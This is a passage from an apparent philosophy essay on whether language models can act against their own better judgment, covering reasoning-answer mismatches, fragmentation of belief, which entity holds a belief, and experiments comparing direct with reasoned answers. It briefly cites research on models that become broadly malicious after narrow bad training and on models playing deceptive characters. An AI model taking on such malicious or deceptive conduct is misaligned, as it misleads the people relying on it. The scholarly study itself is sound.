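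The letter model's separate runs do not fit even the impetuous kind of akrasia that Aristotle describes. He recognises two kinds. In weakness, people deliberate and then fail to stand by their conclusion. In impetuosity, emotion carries them away before they deliberate. The model's direct "yes" resembles impetuosity because no written argument came before it. However, Aristotle also says that the akratic person, before getting into that state, does not think he ought to act as he does, and the model had no earlier view that its "yes" contradicted. It answered in one word because someone told it to, not because it was hasty.

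When a model reverses its answer within a conversation, it says "yes" before it reasons to "no". It had no better judgment to act against when it said "yes", and it abandons that answer afterwards. The case would be different if "yes" continued to guide the model. Suppose it reasons to "no", says that the sender and recipient had never met, and then drafts a reply for the recipient that begins "How good to hear from you again". That would be some evidence that the earlier attitude had survived, although the model might just be copying the usual opening of a friendly letter.

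A mismatch between reasoning and answer comes closest to knowing better, because the argument is still in the text when the model answers. But the text can contain a judgment that the model doesn't hold. The wording of the reasoning also matters. If it ends with "on balance, the letter suggests they had never met", the model may, like Poirot, have assessed the evidence without reaching a verdict. Answering "yes" would then fit Davidson's account of akrasia. If the reasoning ends with "so they had never met" and the model still answers "yes", the case looks more like that of Sam and his wine.

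It is hard to say when a model is compelled to give an answer, because its weights and the preceding text always fix the probability of every token. When researchers write the opening of an answer, the model clearly did not choose those words. For other answers, one possible test is whether stronger reasons would have changed the result. A model that would answer "yes" however strong its own case for "no" is more like an addict acting under compulsion than a person giving in to temptation.

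### Ignorance, a change of mind, a slip or a guess

Even a mismatch that seems to meet all five conditions may have a simpler explanation. Socrates would explain it as ignorance, which here means that the model hasn't taken in its own conclusion. The argument for "no" may be several hundred words back, and the computation that produces the answer may draw on it only weakly. A researcher can test this by asking the model to reread its last paragraph before it answers. If it then says "no", the conclusion was available but the model wasn't using it.

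The argument may also have been lip service that never expressed the model's judgment. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that people who do what they say they ought not to do are often using "ought" in inverted commas, to report what most people would say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this surely happens but is unlikely to explain every case. The explanation deserves more weight for language models than for people, because a model learns from enormous amounts of other people's arguments and can produce a standard one for almost any position.

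A third possibility is that the model changed its mind between the last line of reasoning and the answer. Tenenbaum, in *Akrasia and Irrationality*, considers the same possibility for people. A divorce lawyer has good reasons not to gossip about a famous client and has often resisted the temptation. At a party she tells a salacious story and regrets it at once. If she changed her mind for a moment, she abandoned a stable and well-founded judgment for reasons she could see were bad, then returned to it immediately without learning anything new. Tenenbaum thinks such a change of mind would be at least as irrational as akrasia, and that it is a more complicated explanation of what she did.

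Tenenbaum's argument relies on the lawyer's judgment being stable before and after she spoke, which suggests checking whether a model's judgment is stable too. A model would resemble the lawyer if it argued for "no", answered "yes", and then said "no" again when asked what the letter shows. If it defends "yes" instead, it has more likely changed its mind. The letter model shows little of the stability that Tenenbaum's argument needs, since it argues the other way in a quarter of its reasoned runs.

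A slip is an output that expresses no attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Weakness of Will* describe someone who decides to leave the light off while checking on a sleeping baby, then sneezes so violently that an arm flies up and hits the switch. A model can have a similar accident when the software happens to pick an unlikely token. Three of the letter model's eleven mismatches may be slips, because the contrary answer had a probability of only 4 per cent, and they need no explanation in terms of conflicting attitudes. The other eight are harder to dismiss as slips, because the contrary answer had a probability of 32 per cent, but the answer that agreed with the reasoning was still more likely. For a mismatch to be a convincing candidate for akrasia, the contrary answer would need a probability of more than 50 per cent, so that it would still appear if the software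 always picked the most likely token.

Finally, the answer may be a guess, if the model ends its reasoning undecided but must still say "yes" or "no". Even if a guess fits the preceding argument badly, it doesn't conflict with any judgment the way a belief would.

### Which attitude should give way

Agolli (2026) argues in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* that if an AI system held a conclusion it judged unjustified, it would not follow that the system should drop the conclusion, even if its makers built it to correct its own mistakes.

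Agolli's main example is an agent that examines a software library and infers, by sound reasoning, that an attacker could exploit one of its functions. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one are usually defective. The evaluator finds no particular error, and this time the warning is wrong, but the agent cannot know that. The agent's *self-assessment*, the part that judges whether its conclusions are justified, accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the function is vulnerable.

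An agent can't coherently hold both this belief and this judgment, but it could become coherent by giving up either one. A designer who adds a *veto*, a rule that withdraws every conclusion the self-assessment rejects, goes beyond coherence by always favouring the self-assessment. Philosophers who study evidence about one's own reliability disagree about which one the agent should give up.

- *Defeat views* hold that the warning cancels the support that the source code gave the belief, so the belief should go. Otherwise an agent could dismiss any warning about its reliability by appealing to the very conclusions in doubt.
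- *The right-reason view*, which Michael Titelbaum defends, holds that nobody can be rationally mistaken about what rationality requires. When a warning is misleading, the agent should therefore give up the judgment and keep the belief.
- *Level-splitting views* hold that the source code can continue to justify the belief while the warning justifies the judgment. Neither has to go.

A more practical defence of the veto is that if warnings are usually right and the agent can't tell which ones are wrong, it will do better by always deferring than by never deferring. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, a leading level-splitter, argues along similar lines that people who ignore credible warnings can be criticised even if their beliefs remain justified. Resisting only the misleading warnings would be better still, but she thinks people normally can't do this because they would have to be sensitive to errors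 they had failed to notice.

Agolli replies that an artificial agent might manage it, because the process that determines whether the agent keeps a conclusion could use an internal signal of sound reasoning that is unavailable to its self-assessment. Some findings point in this direction. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. On one set of questions, a probe scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's own assessment of its answers scored 0.74. Kumaran and colleagues found that a model's confidence, measured from its token probabilities, predicted whether it would keep an answer after contrary advice. But these studies concern whether answers are correct, and a model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. Agolli's argument requires a signal of whether the reasoning was sound. Agolli accepts that nobody has shown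 that any current system combines such a signal with a self-assessment that cannot use it.

### The 1,000 warned conclusions

This example shows what would happen if a system did combine them. An agent reaches 1,000 conclusions, and the evaluator warns against all of them. The warning is right in 900 cases, where the agent's reasoning was defective, and wrong in 100, where it was sound. The agent gains a point for keeping a well-founded conclusion, loses a point for keeping an ill-founded one, and scores nothing for giving one up. The internal signal is present in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases and 5 per cent of the ill-founded ones.

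| Policy | Well-founded kept | Ill-founded kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defer to every warning | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep a conclusion if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | +50 |
| Keep it if the signal is present and the self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 | +37 |

Without the signal, deferring is by far the better of the two available policies. With the signal, the agent does best to keep 140 conclusions. About 68 per cent of these are well founded, compared with 10 per cent of all the warned conclusions.

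The last row adds the agent's self-assessment, which Agolli supposes has some information of its own, such as the result of a fallible check on the contested inference. The agent judges 39 of the 140 conclusions justified and 101 unjustified. It is epistemically akratic in those 101 cases, because it keeps the conclusions anyway. Of those conclusions, 57 are well founded and 44 are not, so a veto that discarded them all would lose 57 − 44 = 13 points.

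The self-assessment is nevertheless right about 920 of the 1,000 conclusions. But a veto matters only when the agent would otherwise keep a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and in those cases the self-assessment is wrong more often than right. This is because the signal is present mostly when the reasoning was sound, so the disputed cases include an unusually large share of the self-assessment's mistakes. So a critic's good overall record doesn't show that it should prevail in a disagreement.

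All these figures are Agolli's assumptions, so they show that such a case is possible but don't measure any existing system. The result also depends on the scoring. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion lost *w* points instead of one, the disputed conclusions would together score 57 − 44*w*, which is negative once *w* exceeds about 1.3. In many settings, a false alarm about a security flaw could easily do more than 1.3 times as much harm as a correct report does good, and the veto would then be the better policy.

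Agolli's general principle, *Comparative Authority*, is that an adverse self-assessment still justifies further scrutiny of a conclusion. It justifies withdrawing the conclusion only if there is evidence that doing so would make the agent better at telling sound reasoning from defective reasoning in the disputed cases. Suppose that the agent can check whether its reasoning was sound before it reports a conclusion, with a 0.2-point deduction for checking. Reporting a disputed conclusion is worth about 0.13 points on average without the check and about 0.36 with it. For a conclusion that passes the self-assessment, the values are about 0.95 without the check and 0.77 with it. The agent therefore does best to keep the disputed conclusions and check them before reporting them.

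Sometimes the belief is at fault. In another of Agolli's examples, an auditing agent concludes that a company paid an invoice twice, because two ledger entries share an identifier. Identifiers in this ledger are not unique, and nothing else supports the conclusion. The agent's self-assessment correctly rejects the conclusion, but the agent keeps it. This agent has the same conflict as the one that found the security flaw, but it should revise its conclusion rather than its self-assessment. Training a system to make its conclusions and self-assessments agree wouldn't distinguish these cases either, since the system could reach agreement by making its conclusions or its self-assessments worse.

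Agolli's argument is relevant to the letter model even if the model isn't akratic. It implies that preferring the model's reasoning to its first answer requires evidence about which is more often right when they disagree. People may be tempted to prefer the reasoning just because it includes criticism of the first answer.

### One agent with both attitudes

Agolli's argument about repair would also apply to a system made of two processes that merely produce conflicting outputs. To call the conflict akrasia, one has to show that a single agent holds both attitudes. According to Agolli, getting two outputs from two prompts does not show this. A model may answer one question with "the function can be exploited" and another with "my analysis does not justify that conclusion" simply because the questions differ. The same objection applies to separate runs of the letter.

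Attributing both attitudes to the agent is justified if each has its own effect on the agent's reasoning and behavior. If the agent believes that the function is vulnerable, it should act on this and use it as a premise in later reasoning, not just as a working hypothesis. If it also judges the belief unjustified, that judgment should affect how it reports the finding, whether it asks for a check, and what it says when someone asks if the finding is established.

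Agolli also proposes a two-part experiment based on the double dissociation, which neuropsychologists use to show that two abilities rest on separate mechanisms.

1. Keep the warning and the evaluator's record the same, and change the internal signal. The agent's readiness to keep its conclusion should change, and its self-assessment should not.
2. Keep the signal the same, and change the evaluator's record. The self-assessment should change. Where the signal is strong, the agent should still keep its conclusion.

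In the letter example, researchers would need to identify the signal that keeps the model answering "yes", which might be its confidence in that answer. Weakening the signal should make the model drop "yes" without changing its view of how good its evidence was. Researchers could then restore the signal and tell the model that its first impressions of letters have a good or poor record. The model's view of whether "yes" is justified should change with the record it is given, but it should keep answering "yes" either way. Agolli regards this pattern as the best behavioural evidence that an agent has two attitudes with separate grounds, rather than one attitude that it expresses inconsistently. Someone could still reply that each attitude belongs to a different component, so the attitudes' further roles in reasoning and action also matter.

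Several studies have found that language models often abandon an answer when a user challenges it. This would not count as knowing better. Agolli points out that it is not epistemic akrasia, because the model gives up the belief that its new answer would have to conflict with.

### When the unreflective response is better

A considered judgment can be less wise than the reaction that overrides it, although the phrase "knowing better" suggests otherwise. Aristotle gives the example of Neoptolemus, a character in a play by Sophocles. Odysseus persuades him to tell a lie, but he fails to go through with it because lying pains him. Aristotle remarks that if akrasia were simply a failure to stand by one's decision, this would be a good kind of akrasia.

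Nomy Arpaly (2000) illustrates the point with Emily, who has always thought it best to finish her doctorate in chemistry. She grows restless and sad, but whenever she reconsiders, she discounts these feelings and decides to carry on. In fact the subject doesn't suit her talents, and the students who do well in the programme are very different from her. One day she quits on impulse, against her better judgment. Arpaly argues that Emily acts rationally, since quitting fits far more of her beliefs and desires than staying does. Arpaly writes that "an agent's best judgment is just another belief", and it can be wrong like any other.

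Defenders of the traditional view reply that Emily's thinking is still defective because she went against her own conclusion about what she had most reason to do. They consider this a fault in how she decided, even if things turn out well.

A model could be in Emily's position. Its direct "yes" might reflect many small features of the letter's tone, while its written reasoning discusses only the greeting and the joke because those are easy to put into words. But Emily did not do the right thing by luck, since her feelings were a response to real problems with her life in chemistry. For the cases to be parallel, the direct answer would have to be correct because of features of the letter that bear on whether the two had met, not because the model tends to say "yes".

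Arpaly's argument is about which response is more rational, and doesn't by itself show that the impulsive response is the agent's belief. Emily counts as akratic only because she still believes she ought to stay. Tenenbaum questions whether we can be so sure that agents in such cases hold the belief they act against, and gives the example of Huckleberry Finn. Huck tells himself that he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but doesn't do it because he is fond of him. Philosophers usually say that Huck acted well against his better judgment. Tenenbaum asks why we should trust Huck's musings over his conduct, given that he did the right thing for the right reasons. If a model consistently responded to the right features of letters in its direct answers, and its written arguments against those answers didn't influence anything else it did, we would have similar grounds to doubt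 that the arguments ever expressed its judgment.

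## Views on which the model has no single attitude

A person who acts against her better judgment is one agent with a definite judgment, which she still holds when she acts. Some philosophers describe conflicted minds without making all three of these assumptions. According to *fragmentation*, a single mind can hold several separate sets of beliefs, each active in different circumstances, so the letter model might believe "yes" in one setting and "no" in another. On Schwitzgebel's view, there may be no fact about whether the model believes that the two people had met. Others who write about language models think the two answers may belong to two different believers. Accepting one of these views doesn't require accepting the others.

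### Information for one purpose and not another

David Lewis writes in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982) that he used to think Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and the two were roughly parallel. These can't all be true, but he never believed all three at once, because his beliefs were in overlapping fragments that guided him in different situations. The belief about the street belonged to one fragment and the belief about the railway to another, while the belief that they were parallel belonged to both. Once he put the fragments together, he concluded that both ran roughly north-east to south-west.

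Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, explain the idea with telephone directories. A "reverse" phone book lists the same entries as an ordinary directory but sorts them by number, which makes it much faster to find out whose number you have. Human memory can work the same way. In their example, Jack has a neighbour called Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he replies at once that she lives in 23-H, but he can't produce her name if you ask who lives in 23-H.

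Elga and Rayo represent such a mind with an *access table*. Each row gives a situation that calls for an answer or a choice, and the information immediately available to the person in that situation. For the letter model, a simple table would be:

| Situation | Information available |
|---|---|
| Told to answer at once | The two had met |
| Told to reason first | The two had never met |

A later paper, *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021), puts degrees of confidence in the rows. If we again treat the letter model's frequencies as confidences, the top row has 0.65 for "yes" and 0.35 for "no", and the bottom row has 0.20 and 0.80. Each row adds up to 1, and neither contains the pair that broke the laws of probability, 0.65 for "yes" with 0.80 for "no".

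The table is more informative than the statement that the model believes both things. Elga and Rayo imagine a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but confidently describes a fat, beardless man to a sketch artist. A second witness does the reverse. The description "believes that he had a beard and that he didn't" fits both witnesses, though they would behave differently. Similarly, saying that the model believes both things would not distinguish the letter model from one that answered "no" directly and "yes" after reasoning.

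One could avoid the table by saying that the model believes nothing about the letter until it is asked. Elga and Rayo discuss the same reply in Jack's case, and ask what in his earlier state of mind explains why he can answer one question so quickly. If the explanation is a memory, one still has to say which questions make him recall it. Likewise, something in the model's weights leads it to answer "yes" under one instruction and "no" under the other, so a full description of the model has to mention the instructions.

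In the "reason first" row, a conclusion that takes several hundred words to reach becomes available only once the reasoning is in the text. Sometimes the reasoning may only give the model access to something it already had. Similarly, when Elga and Rayo ask whether any English word ends in "mt", most readers have to think, although they have known how to spell "dreamt" for years. In other cases, such as a long multiplication, the model seems to compute something new. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival approach that explains limited access by how a thinker processes its representations, and that approach may explain the multiplication better.

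Fragmentation weakens the case for akrasia because the two attitudes are not in use at the same time. When the letter model answers immediately, it does not use its "no", much as Aristotle's sleeper does not use what he knows. A mismatch between reasoning and answer is harder to treat this way, since the argument for "no" is already in the text. One would have to say that the model can use the conclusion to continue the argument but not to fill in the answer. Something comparable happens in people. Elga and Rayo describe a brain-damaged patient who could not report the angle of a slot, or turn a card to match it, but who turned the card correctly when she reached out to put it through.

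### How many rows

An access table can fit any behaviour if it has enough rows. Elga and Rayo therefore want the rows to be fine enough to cover as much of the subject's rational behaviour as possible, but coarse enough that the table is a systematic description rather than a list. This balance is hard to strike for language models because a researcher could add a row for every change of wording, such as "answer in one word" or "answer in French", without limit, and a table that only recorded what the model did in each case would predict nothing.

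In the letter example, 96 per cent of the reasoned runs that focus on the stiff greeting end in "no", compared with 32 per cent of those that focus on the private joke. Separate rows for the two kinds of reasoning would therefore predict the answers better than a single row at 80 per cent. However, the focus arose in the model's own reasoning, so a researcher could not set up these situations just by giving an instruction.

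A two-row table, with one row for direct answers and one for reasoned answers, is useful if it predicts answers to requests that weren't used to make it. The rows would capture something general if "reply in three words" produced "yes" about as often as "answer only" does, and if a model told to think before drafting a reply wrote as if to a stranger. If every new request needs its own row, dividing the model's beliefs into fragments only redescribes the inconsistency.

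Even a successful table would not show that the model has two separate stores of belief, because Elga and Rayo leave open what mechanism makes information available and don't require it to have been stored in advance. They borrow a comparison with book buyers who care only that a book ships quickly, whether it comes from a warehouse or the seller prints it on demand. For Audi, by contrast, it matters whether the thinker already had the answer or worked it out when asked.

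### In-between believing

An access table doesn't settle whether the model believes that the two had met. According to Elga and Rayo, Robert Stalnaker relied on the idea that a person believes something if at least one of her belief states entails it. By that rule, the letter model believes both "yes" and "no". Elga and Rayo find such a rule tempting but don't endorse it. It would attribute a great many beliefs to language models, since some prompt will get a model to assert almost anything. They prefer a rule of thumb taken from Schwitzgebel, which is to attribute a belief only if the table predicts enough of the behaviour that ordinary people associate with it.

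Schwitzgebel argues that there is no sharp boundary between having enough of a belief's typical dispositions to count as believing and having too few. In Gilbert Ryle's example, someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so when asked, skate warily, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. A person could do nearly all of these things, about half, or hardly any. There is no exact point at which she starts to believe, so "believes" is a vague word like "tall". Schwitzgebel thinks the same holds on other theories of belief, because an internal state can also fill only part of a belief's role.

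Vague words can still be useful for particular purposes. Schwitzgebel describes a computer that is stable unless it has just run a print job. "It's stable" is a fair answer to a boy who wants to play games on it, but not to a friend who needs to print a dissertation. Juliet, another of his examples, is a philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, yet is more surprised by an insightful comment from a black student than from a white one. To predict which side she will take in a debate, one can say that she believes the races are equally intelligent. A black student deciding whether to take her class would be better off hearing that she doesn't. To describe her carefully in general, one would give neither answer and instead specify how she reacts in which circumstances. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, criticises Schwitzgebel's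 theory of belief but grants that this is the most natural response to such cases.

Being in between is different from being unsure. Elga and Rayo point out that an unsure witness would hesitate, whereas their witness is confident both times. The letter model is a less clear example because its answers vary within each setting. If a model instead said "yes" in 99 of 100 direct runs and "no" in 99 of 100 reasoned runs, calling it 50 per cent confident would not accurately describe either set of runs.

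One way to resist this view is to excuse the direct answers. Ryle's skater may fail to warn others because he hasn't seen them, and that doesn't count against his belief about the ice. A model that had no room to reason might deserve a similar excuse. Schwitzgebel accepts some excuses but says they must have limits, or one could defend any attribution by explaining away the exceptions. Roughly, an excuse fails when accepting it would make the generalisation useless. We lose little by excusing an occasional one-word reply from a model that nearly always reasons before it answers. But if most of its answers are direct, we learn nothing about most of what the model does from a "belief" that excludes them.

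Tamar Gendler offers another way to resist this view. Schwitzgebel reports that she takes belief to be what responds to evidence and argument. On her view, people like Juliet have a belief on one side and an *alief*, or automatic habitual response, on the other. If the letter model's direct "yes" is an alief, its reasoned conclusion can still count as its belief. But a direct answer may respond to evidence too. A researcher could make the greeting warmer, or remove the joke, and see whether the proportion of direct "yes" answers changed in the right direction. If it did, there would be less reason to treat the answer as just a habit.

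If there is no fact about whether the model believes that the two had met, there is also no fact about whether it believes this against its own assessment of the evidence, as epistemic akrasia requires. Akratic action is harder to rule out, because it requires only a judgment, and Schwitzgebel allows that Juliet's judgment is sincere. A model could similarly judge that it ought to answer "no" and then answer "yes", though it is unclear whether it would still hold that judgment when it answered.

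This view may give up too much predictive power. "In between" applies equally to the letter model and to one with the opposite pattern of answers, so we can't use it to predict what either will do next. Schwitzgebel would have us describe the pattern in more detail. That helps, but we would then be predicting from the details, and the word "belief" would add little. Questions that depend on belief, such as whether the model lied when it said "no", may also have no answer.

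### Which entity holds the belief

In the question of what "the model" believes, "the model" can refer to several things. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) compares the main candidates. In the strict sense, the phrase means the design and weights, which are the same in every conversation. A *virtual instance* is the model running on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. Individual machines are poor candidates, because one processor handles many conversations at once and a single conversation can move between data centres.

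Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours the *thread*, a series of instances linked by the memory of a conversation. Each instance receives the conversation so far from the one before, and the thread can continue even when a different model takes over. Chalmers compares threads to the selves in the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one self at work and another at home, and neither remembers the other's life. Two new conversations with the letter model are similarly cut off from each other, though they use the same weights.

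Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" to these threads. In passages quoted by Congdon (2025) in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as showing that belief, whether or not the belief is genuine. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can meet this standard. The two answers about the letter raise the same problem for quasi-beliefs as for beliefs, because an interpreter still has to decide whose behaviour to interpret.

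Goldstein and Lederman's *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025) uses a version of interpretationism that is quoted in Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). The test for whether a system has certain beliefs and desires is how well we can predict its actions by assuming that it has them and is rational. The believer should then be whatever we can predict with a fairly simple, coherent set of attitudes, without dividing the system too finely. Beckmann and Butlin report that Goldstein and Lederman think the model as a whole fails this test because its behaviour varies too much between conversations. However, we can often predict an instance by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and has whatever goals its prompt supplies.

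Beckmann and Butlin add two candidates based on personas. A persona is a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train models to be. On the *instance-persona* view, a mind is the part of one conversation during which a single persona is active. On the *model-persona* view, it is the machinery in a model that produces a given persona, in every conversation where that persona appears. These views give different numbers of believers for the two answers about the letter:

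| Holder of the belief | Two separate runs | One conversation, one model | One conversation, passed to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | One | One | Two |
| Virtual instance | Two | One | Two |
| Thread | Two | One | One |
| Instance-persona | Two | One, unless the persona changes | Two |
| Model-persona | One, if the persona is the same | One, unless the persona changes | Two |

Akrasia requires a single agent, so a disagreement between two believers is not akrasia. Two instances of a model that disagree about the letter are no more akratic than two people who disagree about it.

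Some services send easy messages to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model, so a user might receive a direct answer from one and a reasoned conclusion from the other in the same chat. Beckmann and Butlin argue that such a chat contains two minds, since the new model gets the transcript but cannot use the old model's stored internal values. Researchers found that Claude, while writing a rhyming couplet, had an internal representation of the final word "rabbit" before it began the second line. A different model taking over partway through that line would receive the words written so far but not that representation, and might end the line with "habit". On this view, a reversal after a switch of models is more like a second mind disagreeing with the first than one mind changing its view.

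A model may not persist as a single believer even within one conversation. Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little for a continuing mind. If Birch is right, a model's reasoning and a conflicting answer don't belong to the same believer. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward internal information that isn't in the transcript. In a small experiment, they gave Qwen 3 32B a long conversation in which it had come to present itself as conscious, then altered the stored internal values at its earlier replies without changing the text. Asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a "language model". The result is preliminary, but it suggests that more than the transcript connects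 a model's earlier words to its later ones.

Congdon would divide the believer even further, proposing that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. In principle, one could switch between two models at every token, and Congdon would expect the resulting text to remain coherent, so coherent text need not come from one continuing source. A believer that lasted for only one token could not reason from the stiff greeting to "no".

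The persona views give little reason to assign the two answers to different minds. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and compared their internal states. The states differed most by how closely the role resembled the usual assistant, with teachers and librarians among the closest and ghosts and demons among the furthest. "Answer only" and "reason first" are both ordinary requests to an assistant, so both runs would probably have the same persona. On the model-persona view, both answers would then belong to one mind.

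Beckmann and Butlin consider a similar conflict, in which two users credibly tell the same persona incompatible things in separate conversations. They don't find this much stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because different experiences explain the different beliefs. That explanation is weaker in the case of the letter, because both runs start from the same letter and differ only in the instruction and in what the model goes on to write.

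Dividing the believer makes it hard to hold anyone to an answer. Suppose a model tells a user "yes" on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks for an explanation in a new conversation. If the believer was Monday's instance, Tuesday's has nothing to explain, because it never said "yes". The company that runs the service may still be responsible for the answer, but it wasn't the believer. On the model-persona view, the believer lasts across conversations but shares no memory between them. That view also requires personas to have real boundaries, and Beckmann and Butlin think the evidence for these is so far only partial.

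### Role play

Shanahan's role-play account questions whether the answers express anyone's belief. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) treats the underlying model as a simulator that produces many characters, or simulacra, "in superposition", meaning that several characters remain possible until the text rules some of them out. After "answer only", the next word could come from a character who thinks the two people had met or from one who doesn't. After a paragraph about the stiff greeting, most of the remaining characters would conclude "no". On this account, the model plays whichever character emerges, so it doesn't contradict itself when its answers differ, just as an actor doesn't by playing a priest one night and an atheist the next.

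On this account, a language model cannot show akrasia because there is no single agent and no sincere judgment. Shanahan still allows that larger systems could have beliefs, and *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) argues that we can gradually become less cautious about using the word "belief" as a system gains abilities.

It is also hard to tell when a model is only playing a part. Smith and colleagues think it is unclear whether a model told to play a deceptive character intends to deceive anyone. Evidence from inside the model may help. Beckmann and Butlin cite Sturgeon and colleagues, who found that models could play historical figures convincingly while their internal representations of what is true stayed largely the same. Those representations changed more in models that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow set of bad examples. A researcher could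 likewise compare a model's representations under the instructions "answer only" and "reason first". If the model represented the facts about the letter the same way under both, at least one answer would look like a performance.

### Inconsistent people

Smolin and Wilder reply on behalf of language models that people also give different answers in different settings, and we don't usually conclude that they have no beliefs. Lewis was wrong about Nassau Street or the railway, but he certainly had views about both. People's answers also shift with the framing of a question, and their stated probabilities often break the laws of probability. So inconsistency alone can't rule out belief, and we have to ask how consistent the answers are overall, which Smolin and Wilder set out to measure.

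Congdon thinks models are much more inconsistent. A single instruction to act as a villain reverses a model's apparent beliefs at once, and Congdon doubts that anything so easily reversed is a psychological state. But a human actor's lines reverse just as quickly, and we don't take them as evidence of what the actor believes. Telling a model to reason first is a more serious test because it doesn't involve pretending. Juliet's case shows that even sincere people can respond one way when they argue and another when they react.

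A person who corrects conflicting beliefs can keep the correction, as Lewis did. If a user shows the letter model both of its answers, it may settle on one, but the correction ends with the conversation. Human inconsistency is therefore a good reason not to dismiss a model's beliefs just because its answers conflict, but a weaker reason to think that one lasting believer gave both answers, unless the system has a memory.

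## Experiments that ask the same question both ways

Many experimenters have asked models to answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, usually to learn whether reasoning makes the models more accurate. Their results can also show how much direct answers and reasoned conclusions differ, but only if the models gave the direct answers without reasoning, which often wasn't the case.

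### Obtaining a direct answer

Ariel and colleagues looked at 20 published comparisons and found that in 16 of them nothing stopped the model from writing out its reasoning before its supposedly direct answer. To measure the effect, they tested 29 open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and BIG-Bench Hard (logic and language tasks). Each model answered every question in three ways:

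- after reasoning step by step
- after a request to give only the final answer, without any working
- by force, with at most 16 tokens to complete an answer that the researchers had started.

The requests often failed. Averaged over the models, 43 per cent of requested answers ran past 16 tokens on each of the two mathematics tests, GSM8K and MATH-500, as did 32 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard. The share varied by model, from 0 to 100 per cent on GSM8K. A long answer may only restate the question, so Ariel and colleagues had another language model check a sample of 2,525 requested answers for reasoning, and they compared its labels with those of human raters. The model found a step of reasoning in 63 per cent of the long answers on GSM8K, 68 per cent on MATH-500 and 44 per cent on BIG-Bench Hard, but in at most 1 per cent of the short ones. Multiplying the shares suggests that roughly 27, 29 and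 14 per cent of the requested answers on the three tests contained some reasoning.

This reasoning made the "direct" answers more accurate. On the MATH-500 questions where models gave long requested answers, those answers were right 38.0 per cent of the time, compared with 17.7 per cent for forced answers and 46.9 per cent for reasoned ones. Short requested answers were about as accurate as forced ones. Models also wrote long answers more often on harder questions, where one would most expect reasoning to change the result.

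The most accurate model in the experiment was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model that the researchers ran with its built-in reasoning switched off. When asked for the answer alone, it still wrote long answers to 79 per cent of MATH-500 questions. Reasoning step by step improved its accuracy by 2.7 percentage points over its requested answers and by 16.0 points over its forced ones. Both figures start from the same reasoned accuracy, so the requested answers must have been 13.3 points more accurate than the forced ones. If long requested answers do as well as reasoned ones, and short ones only as well as forced ones, reasoning should improve on the requested answers by

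(1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points

which is close to the 2.7 observed. Most of the gap between the two baselines therefore comes from reasoning that the model did while supposedly answering directly.

In about one pair of models in five, the choice of baseline also reversed which model gained more from reasoning. Requested answers depended heavily on the wording of the request. When the request didn't mention working, practically every requested answer on GSM8K was long, and a third were still long when the researchers forbade working under any circumstances. Forced accuracy stayed between 22.8 and 25.1 per cent under all six wordings they tried.

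The kind of question also matters. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave six models yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They turned off built-in reasoning in five of the models and set it to its minimum in the sixth. A separate model judged whether the text before each answer contained an explicit inference. The researchers then added an instruction to answer directly without any reasoning. For four of the models, they also tried writing the start of the answer themselves.

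| Type of question | Inference before the answer, reasoning off | Inference, with strict instruction added | Accuracy, reasoning off (four models) | Accuracy, answer started for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5% | 0.1% | 84% | 75% |
| Multiple choice | 46% | 5% | 78% | 60% |
| Open-ended | 99.7% | 62% | 84% | 33% |

The open-ended questions were all mathematics, which could have explained part of this pattern. Lei and colleagues therefore rewrote a set of multiple-choice questions with numerical answers in other formats and gave every version to one model, Qwen3-32B. Its responses contained an inference 87 per cent of the time when the question was multiple-choice, 90 per cent when it had to produce the number itself, and 37 per cent when it only had to say whether a proposed answer was correct.

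A requested answer may therefore be partly reasoned, so when it agrees with the reasoned conclusion, the agreement may only be between two pieces of reasoning. A forced answer, by contrast, might be one the model would never have offered. In the tests by Lei and colleagues, some models completed the answer that the researchers had started, explained it, and then revised it. The scoring counted only the first answer. Anyone who treats that answer as the model's belief has to explain why the model changed it when allowed to continue. Ariel and colleagues also warn that starting a reply and cutting it short can change how some models answer, so forcing does more than remove the reasoning.

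The letter question is a yes-or-no question, and simply asking for a direct answer usually works for those. But many flagship models no longer let users switch reasoning off, and these models give a direct answer only if someone asks for it or writes the beginning of it. Researchers can also try to read a model's answer from its internal states before it writes anything.

### What a change in accuracy leaves out

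Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 60 right directly and 80 right after reasoning. Reasoning changed at least 20 answers and could have changed as many as 60.

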